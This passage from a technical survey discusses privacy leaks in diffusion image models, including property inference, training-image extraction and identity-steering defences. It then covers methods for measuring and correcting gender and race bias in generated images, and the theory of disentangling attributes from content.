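Images meant to show old women get only half the push of those meant to show old men. Most images start out young, so some of the intended old women will stay young, and the share of young people will remain above 50%, as it did in all four tests. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only four tests, two of them probably based on 500 images each.

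### Correlated properties give the share away

Even an exact 50% may not hide the original share. Suppose again that 80% of women and 10% of men have long hair, and let w be the share of women in the training data. The share of people with long hair is then

L = 0.8 · w + 0.1 · (1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.7 · w

Suppose that 80% of women and 10% of men have long hair, and that a model trained on data with 30% women reproduces these proportions. Long hair then appears in 31% of its images. If a defence changes the sex of enough people in the images to reach 50% women but leaves hair length unchanged, an attacker who knows how common long hair is in each sex can recover the original share of women as (0.31 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.3. A cruder edit that changed hair along with sex would raise the share of long hair to 45% regardless of the original share of women, so it would not reveal that share. Separating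 sex from hair length more cleanly therefore makes this leak worse.

PriSampler is open to this attack on tabular data, where it changes the finished records. Hu and Pang say that changing one column does not affect the others, so the sex column is perfectly balanced while columns that correlate with sex still reflect the original sex ratio. Their argument that knowing about the defence would not help an attacker holds only if the attacker looks at the protected property alone.

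Discarding surplus samples avoids the problem, because the remaining men and women keep their natural hair, but it is wasteful. If 10% of the generated people are men, the data holder must discard 80% of all samples to get equal numbers of men and women. If 30% are men and 79.4% are young, balancing both sex and age means discarding about 75%, assuming the two are independent.

*QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) raises the objection about correlated properties and proposes a defence for collections of text. The data holder first uses public data to list possible joint distributions of the relevant properties. The method then randomly picks one of the few listed distributions closest to the private data, and a language model rewrites each text to fit the chosen distribution. Because the correlated properties change too, they no longer reveal the original share.

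The guarantee limits how much the release can help an attacker guess the secret. If the best guess was right with probability a before the release, it is right with probability at most a · e^η afterwards. With a = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the limit is 0.221. The proof assumes ideal conditions, including a known limit on how much a text's style depends on its content, and that limit is difficult to estimate in practice. Extending the guarantee to images would require an equally reliable way to edit a portrait to specification, which entanglement makes hard.

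Differential privacy is a poor way to hide what proportion of the training data has a sensitive attribute, because it limits the influence of any one record and a proportion depends on thousands of them. Hu and Pang tested diffusion models trained with differential privacy on 50,000 portraits, 30% of them of men. At a weak level of privacy, the attack estimated the share of men at 24.2%. At a stronger level, the estimate was 44%, mainly because the model had become so much worse that the faces it generated were little more than blurs.

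Few studies have examined this leak in diffusion models. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of risks in these models, lists only Hu and Pang's work under property inference. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since extended the attack to diffusion models that generate networks, such as social networks, in *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models*. In one case, their estimate of the average number of connections was off by 0.005. Their defence flips the least important connections in the training or generated networks.

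### People who reappear in generated images

In the same study of networks, the attackers also exactly reconstructed up to 36% of the training networks from generated ones. Image models can memorise training data too. Wei and colleagues describe an attack by Carlini and colleagues that generated 500 images for each of a set of prompts and looked for near-identical results. It recovered more than a thousand training images from several models, including portraits of individuals. Removing duplicates from the training data reduced the problem.

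A generated copy of a training photograph shows whatever the original showed, including the person's apparent sex, age and race. It also reveals that the person was in the training data, which may be the more sensitive fact if the data come from a cancer clinic. The copy need not be exact, since a new picture of the same face reveals the same things. *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) therefore tests whether a person, rather than a particular photograph, was in the training data. The test is more powerful when the attacker has several pictures of the person.

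### Steering away from a training identity

In *TraceDiffusion*, Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues (2026) try to certify that each generated image doesn't show a particular person from the training data. Every image starts from a named source in that data, keeps the person's labelled attributes and is supposed to lose their identity. The attributes include sex and age in CelebA and diagnoses in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays. The method therefore treats attributes that are usually considered sensitive as part of the content.

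The method uses two encoders. One learns to predict the attribute labels and produces a code z_c of 512 numbers. The other learns to tell people apart and produces a code z_i of 32 numbers. A penalty called CLUB discourages each code from containing the other's information. For the identity code and the attribute labels c, it has the form

B = E[log q(c | z_i)] − E[log q(c | z_i′)]

Here q is a network that predicts the labels from a code, z_i is the person's own code, and z_i′ is the code of someone drawn at random. If q predicts the labels no better from the person's own code than from a random person's, B is zero. When q is accurate, B is an upper bound on the mutual information between code and labels, so lowering B limits that information.

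The separation was incomplete. On CelebA, linear probes predicted the attributes from the identity code with an average AUROC of 0.64, down from 0.82 without the penalty. For people who were not in the encoder's training data, the code still identified the right person 72% of the time. On the X-rays, the AUROC was 0.53.

Two diffusion models then use the two codes, one each. To generate an image, the method inverts the source photograph into a noise map with the identity model and denoises this map with a combination of both predictions:

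ε̃ = ε̂_c(xₜ, z_c) + w · [ε̂_c(xₜ, z_c) − ε̂_i(xₜ, z_i)]

At w = −1 only the identity model remains, and it reconstructs the source. At w = 0 only the attribute model remains. At w = 1, the setting for the released images, the prediction moves away from whatever the identity model adds to the attributes. The codes must therefore be separate, because if the identity code contains hair colour, steering away from the identity also steers away from the person's hair colour.

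Dombrowski and colleagues compared every generated image with the whole training set, using a re-identification model not used in training or sampling. They set its threshold so that about 5% of real photographs of new people would falsely match someone in the training data. The table gives the percentage of generated images that matched the source or another person in the training data.

| | Source, faces | Another person, faces | Source, X-rays | Another patient, X-rays |
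|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (w = −1) | 96.9% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 5.8% |
| Attribute model only (w = 0) | 40.3% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 15.3% |
| Guided (w = 1) | 1.3% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 24.3% |
| Real images of new people | – | 5.4% | – | 5.5% |

On face images, guidance removed almost all matches to the source without creating matches to other people. On X-rays, it removed matches to the source, but nearly a quarter of the images matched another training patient. No guidance strength tested between 0 and 1.5 lowered this share to the level found in real images.

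The method starts from an inverted noise map, which carries much of the source's identity into the new image. The large fall in source matches partly undoes this problem. When the attribute model started from random noise instead, without guidance, only 0.7% of the faces and 0.1% of the X-rays matched the person whose attributes it had used. The inverted start does add a record of which training person to check each image against. That record identifies people in the training data, so the data holder can show it to an auditor but can hardly publish it.

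### How far the certificate can be trusted

A second re-identification model, which Dombrowski and colleagues call the Oracle, is used to certify images. An image passes if the Oracle matches the unguided version to its source but does not match the guided version to the source or any of the source's five nearest neighbours. Only 47.6% of the CelebA sources and 22.7% of the X-ray sources led to an image that passed.

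The two re-identification models give very different results. The Oracle matches 32.5% of the guided faces and 47.3% of the guided X-rays to their source, compared with 1.3% and 0.1% in the independent audit. Some of the Oracle's matches are probably false alarms, since it misjudges about 12% of ordinary pairs of CelebA photographs and the guided images deliberately share the source's attributes. But the experiment doesn't show which model is right about a given image, and an attacker may have a better model than either. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the certificate does not formally guarantee privacy.

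To measure usefulness, they trained classifiers on generated images and tested them on real ones. The table shows the average AUROC, in percent.

| Training images | CelebA | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 93.73 | 79.31 |
| Guided, from random noise | 91.99 | 74.28 |
| Guided, from the source's noise map | 91.86 | 70.50 |

Starting from a named source led to a loss of 0.12 points on faces and 3.78 on X-rays. The X-ray loss varied by finding and was 7.2 points for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), 6.0 for an enlarged heart and 5.3 for collapsed lung tissue. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute this to findings that involve lasting changes in anatomy. An enlarged heart has much the same outline in all of a patient's X-rays, so the identity encoder can use the outline to recognise the patient. Steering away from the patient then alters the outline, but the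 image is still labelled as showing an enlarged heart, so a classifier trained on such images learns from wrong examples.

This explanation fits the enlarged heart well but consolidation less well, because consolidation often comes from pneumonia and clears up within weeks. The probe results also gave no reason to expect the loss, since the probes found less attribute information in the identity code for X-rays than in the one for faces. However, the probes were linear and may have missed information that the diffusion model could use.

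TraceDiffusion does not protect against property inference. Each generated image keeps the labelled attributes of its source, so a set with one image per training photograph contains about as many women, and about as many patients with each disease, as the original data.

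## Unequal and stereotyped images, and how generation is corrected

Real generators don't always produce women and men in the same proportions as the training data, and some evidence suggests that they exaggerate existing imbalances. For *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) trained diffusion models on two collections of face photographs and used classifiers to label the generated faces. Women made up 55.3% of the 70,000 photographs in one collection and 58% of the faces generated by the model trained on it. The other collection held 28,760 photographs of people labelled black or white, and the white share rose from 57.5% in the photographs to 66% in the generated faces.

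The samples are too large for chance to explain the difference, but labelling may explain part of it. The training shares appear to come from the datasets' own labels, and the generated shares from classifiers. The race classifier was 97% accurate on real photographs, so its errors would have moved the share by only about 3 points even if they all went in one direction. The effect could be larger if the classifier was less accurate on generated faces.

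Perera and Patel also trained models on equal numbers of black and white faces. With 5,000 or 10,000 photographs, these models still generated mostly white faces, but they also fitted their data badly. At 10,000 photographs, their FID was 97 for white faces and 89 for black ones, compared with 18 and 17 for a generative adversarial network. The imbalance may therefore be due more to poor training than to a general property of diffusion models.

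In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025), Zhang, Lin and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by applying one classifier to both real and generated images. They trained diffusion models on CelebA without labels or guidance, then compared 10,000 generated portraits with real ones that neither the generator nor the classifier had trained on. The share of portraits classified as having an attribute differed between the two sets by an average of 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes, including the label "male", and 3.25 points for graded attributes, including "young".

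The difference depends largely on the classifier's threshold. For example, a classifier might score each face and label it young if the score is above zero. If the scores follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and every generated face scores 0.1 higher than a real one, the share labelled young rises by 4 points. If the scores instead form two equal clusters around −3 and 3, the same change raises the share by less than 0.05 points. For a graded attribute, a barely visible change in the faces can therefore cause a large shift in the share.

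For perceived sex, a well-trained model without prompts probably stays close to its training data. The 8.5-point shift in race remains unexplained because CelebA has no race label, so the test can't be repeated for race. Zhang and colleagues also found larger shifts in a smaller diffusion model, so the size of the shift depends on the model as well as the classifier.

Text-to-image models add another possible cause, classifier-free guidance, which Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out. Guidance of strength w favours images roughly in proportion to

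p(x | c) · [p(x | c) / p(x)]^w

Suppose men make up 80% of the engineers in the training data and 50% of all the people in it. If guidance acted on sex alone, w = 1 would give men a weight of 0.8 · (0.8/0.5) = 1.28 and women 0.2 · (0.2/0.5) = 0.08, so 94% of the generated engineers would be men. Real samplers follow this formula only approximately. Zhang and colleagues recount mixed evidence on Stable Diffusion. Friedrich and colleagues found that the model amplified imbalances in its training images, while Seshadri, Singh and Elazar attributed most of the apparent amplification to differences between training captions and test prompts.

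### What equal counts leave out

These studies count people, but they don't record what the people are doing. Suppose that two models each draw 100 engineers:

| | Men working | Men posing | Women working | Women posing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Model B | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

Model A draws four times as many male engineers as female ones, but it shows half of the men and half of the women working, so the activity carries no information about sex. Model B draws 50 men and 50 women, but knowing only whether an engineer is working is enough to guess their sex correctly in 80% of the pictures. The mutual information between activity and sex is zero in model A and 0.28 bits in model B.

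A correction can even introduce a stereotype. If the vector that turns a man into a woman also makes the person pose, then steering half of the images with it will balance the number of men and women but make the women pose more often than the men.

### Men at work, women posing

Current generators resemble model B even when the prompt specifies the person's gender. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, call this depiction bias. Their audit, POSE, covers 20 occupations and four generators, and it doesn't begin with a list of stereotypes to look for:

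1. Generate pairs of images from the same starting noise, with prompts that differ only in the word "man" or "woman".
2. Have a vision-language model, which reads images and writes text, describe each person's activity, gaze, expression, clothing and so on without mentioning gender.
3. Group the phrases into a fixed vocabulary of 533 to 599 concepts per generator, and ask the vision-language model whether each concept applies to each image.
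4. Subtract each concept's frequency among the men from its frequency among the women. Then subtract the same difference for prompts that name no occupation.

The last subtraction leaves the role-specific gap, the part that the occupation adds.

All four generators more often showed men performing a task or looking down at their work, and women idle or posing. Men also appeared with more of the job's tools, such as a hose, a mop or a gavel. One generator, PixArt-Σ, showed the man doing the work in 18 of the 20 occupations, including some in which most workers are women. The gaps in posture appeared only when the prompt named a job, not in plain portraits of men and women.

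Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the generator. Unlike the posture gap, the age gap already appeared in plain portraits. In three generators, it was wider for better-paid jobs.

The direction of these gaps is more certain than their size. In 800 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, women were performing a task 6 points less often than men according to the original vision-language model, and 19 points less often according to another model. Every main gap had the same direction under both models.

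### Averaging the early predictions

Each pair of images starts from the same noise, so Chakraborty and colleagues could track when the two diverge. The difference in layout reached 80% of its final size after 11% to 12% of the denoising steps in three generators, and after 25% in PixArt-Σ. When they used the prompt for one gender in the early steps and the prompt for the other afterwards, the image kept 57% to 81% of the original layout. In the same three generators, it showed the newly requested gender in only 50% to 81% of cases. The attribute-switching experiments on earlier models also produced this kind of carry-over from the first prompt.

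Their correction, early attribute marginalization, therefore avoids choosing a gender at the start. For the first K steps it uses the average of two predictions:

ε̃ = ½ · ε̂(xₜ, t, c_man) + ½ · ε̂(xₜ, t, c_woman)

After the first K steps, the method uses only the requested prompt. K ranges from 6 of 28 steps in FLUX.1-dev to 20 of 50 in Stable Diffusion 2.0. Two requests that differ only in gender and start from the same noise have identical first K steps, so their images share most of their layout.

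Treated as a score, the average of the two predictions points toward images for which √(p(x | man) · p(x | woman)) is high, so it favours layouts that are plausible for both genders. A layout with probability 0.3 for both gets a value of 0.3, while one with probability 0.6 for men and 0.1 for women gets only 0.24. In FLUX.1-dev, averaging the two prompt embeddings instead of the predictions aligned the layouts equally well, but only 84% of the images showed the requested gender.

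The audit summarises the effect by scoring how closely each image's activity, gaze, pose, framing and objects match the way the generator depicts women in other occupations. The table shows the standardised difference between women's and men's scores and the share of the role-specific gap that remains in these structural concepts.

| Generator | Score difference before | Score difference after | Role-specific gap left | Requested gender shown |
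|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 38% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 28% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.56 | 0.12 | 42% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.14 | 40% | 100.0% |

The score difference fell by 79% to 97%, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out in that score. If women hold fewer tools than before but now look at the work more often than men, the score can be near zero while both gaps remain. The role-specific measure avoids this by adding up the absolute values of the gaps, and it fell by 58% to 72%. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, an older method called Fair Diffusion reduced the score difference to 0.02 but increased the role-specific gap to 129% of its original size, because it reversed some of the stereotypes.

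Early averaging also changed other properties. The share of images showing women at work rose by 3.4 to 10.2 percentage points, while the share showing men at work fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points, so part of the improvement comes from showing men working less. Differences in expression and clothing, which form later in denoising, fell by only 13% to 28%, and the age gap by 29% to 40%. The tendency to give jewellery only to the woman grew by 1 to 5 points in every generator.

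### Steering with a pair of prompts

When the prompt doesn't specify a gender, the generator has to choose one. FairGen makes this choice for each image and then steers the predicted noise toward it. Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *FairGen*, combine the ordinary prediction with the difference between two others:

ε̃ = γ · ε̂(xₜ, t, c) + (1 − γ) · I · [ε̂(xₜ, t, c_woman) − ε̂(xₜ, t, c_man)]

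Setting I to 1 steers the image toward a woman, and setting it to −1 steers it toward a man. γ sets the balance between the prompt and the correction. A language model writes c_woman and c_man by adding a gender to the user's prompt, so the two texts differ only in gender.

Choosing the gender by tossing a coin would often leave small sets unbalanced. Ten fair tosses give exactly five heads only 25% of the time. FairGen instead keeps a memory of earlier results for groups of similar prompts. If most of the programmers it has generated were men, it steers the next one toward a woman. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that storing embeddings of users' prompts in this memory may conflict with privacy terms.

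They tested the method on prompts from a collection of 2,000 covering areas such as healthcare, finance and sport. On Stable Diffusion 2, the bias score for gender fell from 0.734 to 0.231. Their printed formula, the average distance from a target share of 0.5, cannot exceed 0.5, so the scores are useful only for comparing methods. Age was much harder to balance (0.894 to 0.683), and so were gender, race and age together (0.709 to 0.601).

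The correction worked best in the middle quarter of the steps. Applied in the first quarter, it left a gender score of 0.496, more than twice the score for the middle quarter. This result may be compatible with the POSE finding that early steps matter most, because the later steps follow different kinds of prompt in the two experiments. In FairGen they follow a prompt such as "engineer", which can pull the picture back toward a man, while in POSE they follow a prompt that names a gender. Early steps may settle the layout in both cases without always settling the gender.

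Kang and colleagues measured side effects only by how well CLIP matched the image to the prompt, a score that fell slightly from 0.276 to 0.270. That score would hardly change if posture or clothing changed in ways the prompt doesn't mention. The difference between the two predictions contains everything the model associates with "woman" rather than "man". According to the POSE audit, that includes posing for the camera, so FairGen may balance the numbers of women and men while adding this stereotype.

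### Guiding a whole batch

Another approach is to correct h-space, the features at the bottleneck of the U-Net. In *Balancing Act*, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) first tried assigning a gender to each image and guiding the image toward that gender with a linear classifier on these features. Many of the resulting faces were distorted. The classifier works well only late in denoising, when some faces already have strongly feminine features, and pushing such a face toward "male" can ruin it.

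Their alternative, distribution guidance, sets a target only for the batch as a whole. At each step, the classifier estimates the probability pᵢ that image i will show a man. The method averages these estimates over the batch, often 100 images, and measures the distance L between the average and the target. It then moves all the features to reduce that distance:

hᵢ ← hᵢ − γ · ∂L/∂hᵢ

The gradients show why distribution guidance is gentler. With a linear classifier, ordinary guidance toward "male" pushes image i in proportion to 1 − pᵢ, while distribution guidance pushes it in proportion to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), multiplied by a factor shared by the whole batch.

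| Estimated probability of a man | Push when guiding each image | Push when guiding the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Guiding each image separately pushes hardest on the faces furthest from the target, while guiding the batch as a whole mostly changes faces that could still take either value of the attribute. Parihar and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments, where faces near the classifier's boundary changed easily and the others became distorted.

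The method was tested on a model that generates celebrity portraits. The imbalance score is zero when the groups have equal shares, and its initial value for gender was 0.178, which corresponds to a split of about 63 to 37.

| | Imbalance, gender | FID, gender | Imbalance, race | FID, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.178 | 54.6 | 0.334 | 60.0 |
| Guiding each image | 0.113 | 51.5 | 0.184 | 56.5 |
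| Guiding the batch | 0.049 | 50.3 | 0.113 | 52.4 |

The FID values compare the generated faces with a balanced set of photographs, so part of the improvement comes from better balance rather than better image quality. Adding a fixed vector in h-space lowered both gender imbalance and FID further, to 0.001 and 37.4. Parihar and colleagues nevertheless found visible artefacts in the resulting images, so FID is evidently a poor measure of the distortions they wanted to avoid.

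On Stable Diffusion, guiding the batch lost almost all its advantage over guiding each image. For pictures of doctors, the imbalance was 0.355 without guidance, 0.021 with guidance on each image, and 0.015 with guidance on the batch.

None of these measures shows whether hair, age or background changed along with gender. Distribution guidance may also add men who look less varied than men in photographs if it mainly converts faces whose gender was already ambiguous.

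### Adding an attribute where the person is

A correction that acts on the whole picture can change the surroundings too. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, give the example of the prompt "face of successful man with his house". When earlier methods made the man black or Indian, they also made the house look poorer. The paper's method, Entanglement-Free Attention, is designed to change only the person.

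It modifies cross-attention, the part of the U-Net through which the prompt affects the image. Each location in the feature map has a query vector, and each word in the prompt has a key vector and a value vector. The match between query and key determines how much of the word's value the location receives:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. The new method adds the values V_a of an attribute prompt such as "a female person". A small network A looks at the features z and predicts how much of these values each location should receive:

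output = softmax([QKᵀ / √d, A(z)]) · [V, V_a]

The researchers train A on generated images of people who have the attribute, with masks that mark where each person is. The training covers two situations:

- The prompt agrees with the image, as when a noisy picture of a woman comes with "a female person". A penalty then keeps the added attention near zero everywhere, because the picture needs no correction.
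- The prompt contradicts the image, as when the same picture comes with "a male person". The network must now help the model to restore the woman inside the mask, while a penalty discourages added attention outside it.

During generation, the method picks an attribute at random and needs no mask.

Park, Lee and colleagues tested the method on 36 occupations, with 160 images each. Their measure of imbalance is 0 when the groups have equal shares and 1 when everyone belongs to the same group. To see what else changed, they compared each corrected image with the original generated from the same starting noise. Background fidelity, measured in decibels, covers only the area around the person. An increase of ten decibels means the squared error is a tenth as large. The similarity score covers the whole image and is 1 when nothing has changed.

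The table compares the method with Interpret Diffusion, which adds a fixed vector to h-space, and with a version of Concept Algebra, which changes the predicted noise. Park, Lee and colleagues adapted this version to aim directly at "female person" or "male person".

| Method | Gender imbalance | Background fidelity | Similarity of the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, uncorrected | 0.71 | – | – |
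| Interpret Diffusion | 0.26 | 17.2 | 0.62 |
| Adapted Concept Algebra | 0.02 | 19.2 | 0.73 |
| Entanglement-Free Attention | 0.06 | 32.5 | 0.92 |

Adapted Concept Algebra balances gender slightly better than Entanglement-Free Attention but changes the background far more. The imbalance of 0.06 remaining with Entanglement-Free Attention is about what 160 fair coin tosses would produce, so the method seems to produce the chosen attribute nearly every time. Training without masks lowered the background fidelity only to 29.3, so most of the localisation must come from the attention mechanism and the penalty on unnecessary changes.

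Keeping the layout should also reduce the depiction gap, because a woman who replaces a working man will probably still be working. No one has run the POSE audit on this method, but Chakraborty and colleagues used a similar edit as an upper bound, and turning pictures of men into pictures of women left only 2% to 5% of the role-specific gap. Likewise, if the original shows a female nurse posing, the man who replaces her will probably pose too.

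The method can still change hair and clothes, which lie inside the masks. It also has trouble changing race when the original picture has no clear face. Balancing gender and race together lowered the background fidelity to 25.6.

### Changing the prompt embedding

The simplest corrections change the text embedding and leave the image network alone. Li, Hu and colleagues, in *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*, add a small linear network M after the text encoder. It receives the embedding f of a neutral prompt, such as "an image of a doctor", and the embeddings fⱼ of versions that name a gender or race. It maps these to v and vⱼ. Training minimises

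L = L_text + λ · L_fair

L_text is the average squared distance between the old and new embeddings, and keeping it small should preserve the prompt's meaning. L_fair is the standard deviation of the distances from v to each vⱼ. For gender, it is zero when "doctor" is equally far from "male doctor" and "female doctor".

Li and colleagues motivate this by comparing about a hundred images for each of many occupations. Most occupations whose neutral embedding was closer to the male version also produced more men. But equalizing the distances doesn't guarantee equal numbers of men and women, because the mapped embedding is the same for every picture of a doctor, and the image network and the starting noise still determine each doctor's gender. The network could, for example, generate men from the midpoint 90% of the time. Apart from keeping the embedding close to the original, the loss doesn't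 constrain anything else in the picture.

Embedding Arithmetic avoids this uncertainty by picking one of its gender or race vectors at random for each image. Sambandham and Schön tested this on four occupations not used to compute the vectors, generating 100 images for each. They measured diversity by entropy, which is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 1 if all groups are equally common. In FLUX.1-dev, gender entropy rose from 0.08 to 1.00 for mechanics and from 0.00 to 0.95 for nurses.

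The gender vectors had no consistent effect on racial diversity. Across both models and all four occupations, race entropy fell in four cases, rose in three and stayed the same in one. For firefighters in Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, it fell from 0.47 to 0.36. With only 100 images per case, these changes are weak evidence of a side effect in either direction.

Vectors for combinations such as "black female" raised race entropy to between 0.79 and 0.98 in every case. For nurses in FLUX.1-dev, these combined vectors balanced gender less well than the gender vectors did (0.68 compared with 0.95). The occupations usually remained recognisable. An ensemble of three visual question-answering models gave mechanics in FLUX.1-dev an average score of 0.60 for looking like mechanics, down from 0.64. Sambandham and Schön didn't measure changes in posture or background.

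The vector affects everyone in the picture, so a prompt such as "a team of doctors" could produce a team of women in one image and a team of men in the next. The numbers of women and men would be balanced over many images even though no single team would be mixed.

### Which proportion to aim for

All of these methods need a target for each group's share of the images, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Li and colleagues define a fair model as one that produces every group equally often for each occupation. Kang and colleagues note that other people expect the images to reflect each group's actual share in society. These targets differ widely for some occupations in the POSE audit, since women make up 2.9% of electricians and 92.1% of hairdressers in the United States.

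One argument for equal shares is based on how images affect viewers. Chakraborty and colleagues cite evidence that images influence beliefs about who does which job and that people judge someone as less competent if the person doesn't seem to fit the role. Most users also generate too few images at a time to see real proportions. If 2.9% of the generated electricians are women, a set of four will contain no woman 89% of the time. Matching real proportions is also difficult in practice, because reliable statistics don't exist for prompts such as "a successful person", and where they do exist, someone must still choose a country and a year.

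The argument for generating groups in their real proportions is accuracy. Someone illustrating a report on the construction industry may want the pictures to show how few women work in it, and equal numbers of men and women would hide that problem. Generated patient records need real proportions for the same reason. However, matching real proportions can perpetuate the effects of past exclusion, and it would justify showing almost no women as electricians for as long as few women do the job.

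Equal shares also depend on how researchers define the groups. The target for each race is 25% if there are four groups and 16.7% if there are six. Sambandham and Schön used white, black, Asian and Indian, and left out Hispanic and Middle Eastern people because their classifier often mistook members of both groups for Indian. Their target is therefore 25% for each of the four groups, with no share for the two they left out.

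It is therefore better to choose the target proportions based on what the images are for than on a general definition of fairness, and the best proportions can be neither equal nor realistic. Parihar and colleagues started with a classifier training set of 10,000 photographs of white people and 1,000 of black people, then added 9,000 generated faces, all of black people. The classifier's accuracy rose from 76% to 91% for black women and from 70% to 91% for black men, while it fell by about 2 points for white people.

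Most of these methods accept unequal targets, but these can be harder to reach than equal ones. When Parihar and colleagues set a target of 80% men for the portrait model, distribution guidance reduced the distance from the target from 0.478 to 0.168. The remaining distance was less than a third as large when the target was equal numbers of men and women.

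## When content and attribute can be separated in principle

Steering a trained model's samples toward chosen proportions does not separate attribute from content in its codes. A more ambitious aim is to train a model whose codes keep the two apart from the start. Whether this can work depends on what information is available for training besides the images.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that images alone are not enough. Their theorem concerns data generated from two or more independent factors z₁, …, z_d. For any such factors, there are infinitely many invertible maps f with two properties:

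- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every component of f(z) depends on every component of z (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere).

Two factors are enough to see the problem. Let s be how feminine a face looks and c how long the hair is, and suppose that they are independent and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

a = (s + c)/√2,  b = (c − s)/√2

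The two-dimensional bell curve is round, so a and b are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder that first converts a and b back into s and c produces the same faces with the same frequencies. But raising a by 1 raises both s and c by 0.71. It is impossible to tell from unlabelled photographs, however many there are, which pair of factors is the true one, so a method that uses only photographs must be wrong about one of the two models. The same construction works for factors that don't follow a bell curve if we convert each one to a bell curve by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back.

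The proof covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Separation could still succeed in practice if a network's design happens to favour the right one of the equivalent codes. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders (not diffusion models) on seven sets of simple images, using six methods meant to separate factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the results. Settings and random starting values mattered more, and no measure computed without labels could identify the good runs.

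A variational autoencoder computes a mean code and adds noise to it, and people normally use the mean code as the representation. Stronger penalties made the components of the noisy code less correlated, but in most of these methods they made the components of the mean code more correlated.

### A code with an information budget

Sensitive attributes are an easier case in one respect, because the data holder often has labels for them. Wang, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?*, study a diffusion model that has labels for one factor and none for the rest. They call the labelled factor the style, G, and everything else the content, Z. In a voice recording, G might be the speaker and Z the words; in a portrait, G would be the sensitive attribute. A function ψ combines the two, with a little Gaussian noise N of standard deviation δ:

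X = √(1 − δ²) · ψ(Z, G) + N

The theory assumes that Z and G are independent and that the clean image determines both.

An encoder turns X into a bottleneck code Ẑ, which should end up holding the content. The denoising network then receives the noisy image Xₜ, the code, the label and the time step. Training minimises

L = E‖ŝ(Xₜ, Ẑ, G, t) + Nₜ/σₜ‖² + γ · max(0, I(Ẑ; X) − ρ)

Here ŝ is the network's estimate of the score, Nₜ is standard Gaussian noise, and σₜ is the scale of the added noise. The first term is the usual denoising error. The second penalises any information the code contains about the image beyond ρ bits.

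Suppose there are eight equally likely poses and two equally likely sexes. A picture then contains 4 bits of information, 3 for the pose and 1 for the sex. The network gets the sex from the label, so a 3-bit code is enough if all 3 bits describe the pose. If half a bit of the code repeated the sex, only 2.5 bits would remain for the pose, and the network would make more denoising errors.

The general argument has the same form. Leaving the small noise aside, any code that restores the image together with G satisfies

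I(Ẑ; G) = I(Ẑ; X) − I(Z; X)

If ρ equals I(Z; X), the right side is at most zero. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the code and the attribute must be independent. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this with noise, in which the mutual information between code and attribute falls below any chosen level, up to a constant factor, if the data is smooth enough, δ is small enough and γ is suitable.

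However, the data holder has to know the budget, and nobody knows how many bits of content a portrait contains. A budget that is too small loses content, while one that is half a bit too large permits up to half a bit of leakage, which is half the information needed to determine a person's sex. The guarantee also covers only Ẑ, not a noise code computed from the original photograph.

### Independent codes that scramble the content

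A code can be independent of the attribute and still fail as a description of the content. Wang and colleagues call this content distortion and construct an example in which the code is the content multiplied by the attribute's sign. Suppose that Z is the angle of a person's head, positive to the right and negative to the left, with both directions equally common. The encoder records the angle correctly for women and reverses its sign for men:

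| Person | Code |
|---|---|
| Woman, 30° to the right | +30 |
| Woman, 30° to the left | −30 |
| Man, 30° to the right | −30 |
| Man, 30° to the left | +30 |

Sex cannot be predicted from the code, and a decoder given the sex can recover the angle. But if someone changes the label of a woman looking right to "man", the decoder draws a man looking left. A probe would not detect this fault, and neither would a comparison of the overall distributions, since the generated images still have as many heads turned each way as before.

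The example is also a privacy failure, because someone who has the code and can see which way the head is turned can work out the sex. In the earlier terms, with the angle as the task label, I(Ẑ; G) is zero but the conditional leakage I(Ẑ; G | Z) is one bit. Wang and colleagues suspect that ordinary speech and image data make codes without this fault more likely, since earlier methods worked well without guarding against it.

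Their remedy uses augmented pairs. For each image X with content Z and attribute G, the data holder makes a second version X′ with the same content and a different, independently chosen attribute G′. The encoder sees X′, and the network must restore X:

L_pair = E‖ŝ(Xₜ, Ẑ(X′), G, t) + Nₜ/σₜ‖²

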